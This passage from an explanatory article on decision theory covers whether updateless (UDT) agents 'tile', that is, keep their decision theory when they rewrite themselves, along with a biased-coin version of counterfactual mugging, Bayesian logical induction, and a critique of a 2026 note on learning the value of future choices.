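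Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when a theory tiles. He saw binding oneself and acting later as different ways for an agent to compute its policy, a difference that fairness is supposed to make irrelevant. The critic agreed that assuming fairness would probably defeat the counterexample, but doubted that the assumption is true in practice. Someone who programs an AI to take a certain action may be making a choice correlated mostly with those of other humans, while a superintelligence that considers the same action a thousand years later may be correlated mostly with other superintelligences.

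The critic's doubt is well founded, and it matters most in the situations that motivated UDT, where an agent's choice is evidence about what others do. The assumption is mild when nobody copies or predicts the agent. Demski said that if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but chose its successors sensibly, he would count that as a success. He also thought it quite plausible that the theory needs to be generalised.

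### Agents that have to think

A real agent also has to calculate, and its beliefs before calculating make a poor prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that always deferred to them would be acting on arbitrary beliefs. Demski and colleagues want an agent to use the results of its calculations whenever doing so benefits it, just as an updateless agent can use ordinary evidence.

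They illustrate the idea with a new version of counterfactual mugging. As before, a policy of paying costs 10 dollars after heads and earns 100 after tails, but this time the coin is biased. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Suppose that after tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. If the demonstration makes the probability of heads *q*, a policy of paying is worth

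$$-10q+100(1-q),$$

which is positive only if *q* is below 10/11. After *n* heads in *n* demonstration tosses, the probability of another head is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine heads in a row bring it to exactly 10/11, and the agent is indifferent. After ten, it should refuse.

Now suppose that Omega instead pays the 100 dollars with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11, and the probability of eleven is 1/12. Before the demonstration, the expected cost of a policy of paying after ten heads is 10 × 1/12, or about 0.83 dollars. But the policy adds 1/11 to the chance of receiving 100 dollars when the final toss is tails, which is worth ½ × 100 × 1/11, or about 4.55 dollars. The agent should therefore pay, however strongly the demonstration suggests heads.

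In both versions, a UDT 1.1 agent takes the evidence from the demonstration into account if and only if Omega does. If calculation works like evidence, an agent should use its calculations unless ignoring them would bring a benefit elsewhere.

Stating this exactly requires defining what an agent "observes" when it thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest that the observation is the agent's complete list of beliefs. But a sentence listing every probability in a logical inductor is longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability so far. Eisenstat's unpublished remedy, Bayesian logical induction, assigns probabilities to these long sentences too, so that every change in probabilities becomes an ordinary update on learning the new probabilities. A sentence's probability today must then exactly equal the expected value of its probability tomorrow, whereas in an ordinary logical inductor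 the two are only approximately equal.

These rules also allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so to give any change probability zero. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying and propose further rules. Under one, from Soto, an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, even those too long to have a price. They conjecture that some set of such rules will give UDT 1.0 a tiling theorem for agents with limited computation, but they have no such theorem.

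In February 2026 Demski was still looking for an achievable next step. The page *Abram Demski*, from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes a project that sets updatelessness aside. One logical inductor models the progress of human science and philosophy, another models the progress of AI, and the question is when one should trust the other.

### Learning what one's own choices are worth

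A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the requirement that an agent know the value of its future choice with a process for learning that value. The note is unsigned but appears on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student.

The note's opening theorem is correct. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification over staying unchanged by at most ε, because the later steps in the proof of Theorem 3 don't enlarge the error. The register agent that valued waiting at 9.8 instead of 20 undervalued it by 10.2 and preferred the patch by 9.2.

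The note then supposes that the agent faces the same choices repeatedly, and argues that the average shortfall tends to zero. An attractive feature is that the agent can learn a patch's value without installing it, by pretending to patch itself and then giving the response the patch would have forced. But the proof measures how far the agent's actual choices fall short of the best ones, while faith in joint argmax concerns what the agent expects from its choices. An agent that writes 2 and 6 every time makes no mistakes, yet its shortfall is still 10.2 if it continues to assign a 1 per cent chance to writing 3 and 5. The note also requires the agent's beliefs to become well calibrated, which might close this gap, but the proof treats the two quantities as the same and doesn't show that calibration does so.

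Even with that step, a vanishing average shortfall is weak protection against the agent rewriting itself. A shortfall of 10.2 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on occurs only seven times in the first million rounds, so the average is negligible, but the agent could still prefer to rewrite itself in any of those seven rounds.

The result also needs one of three extra conditions. The first is that the agent's response in one situation is independent of its response in the other. The second is that its actual response in one situation is the best one to pair with every response it could give in the other. The third is that the agent keeps trying every combination of unmodified actions forever, though ever more rarely. For the register agent, this means writing 3 and 5 infinitely often. Seven such trials in a million rounds would lower its average score by only about 0.007 points a round, but a trial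 that did irreversible damage would leave no later rounds over which to average out the loss.
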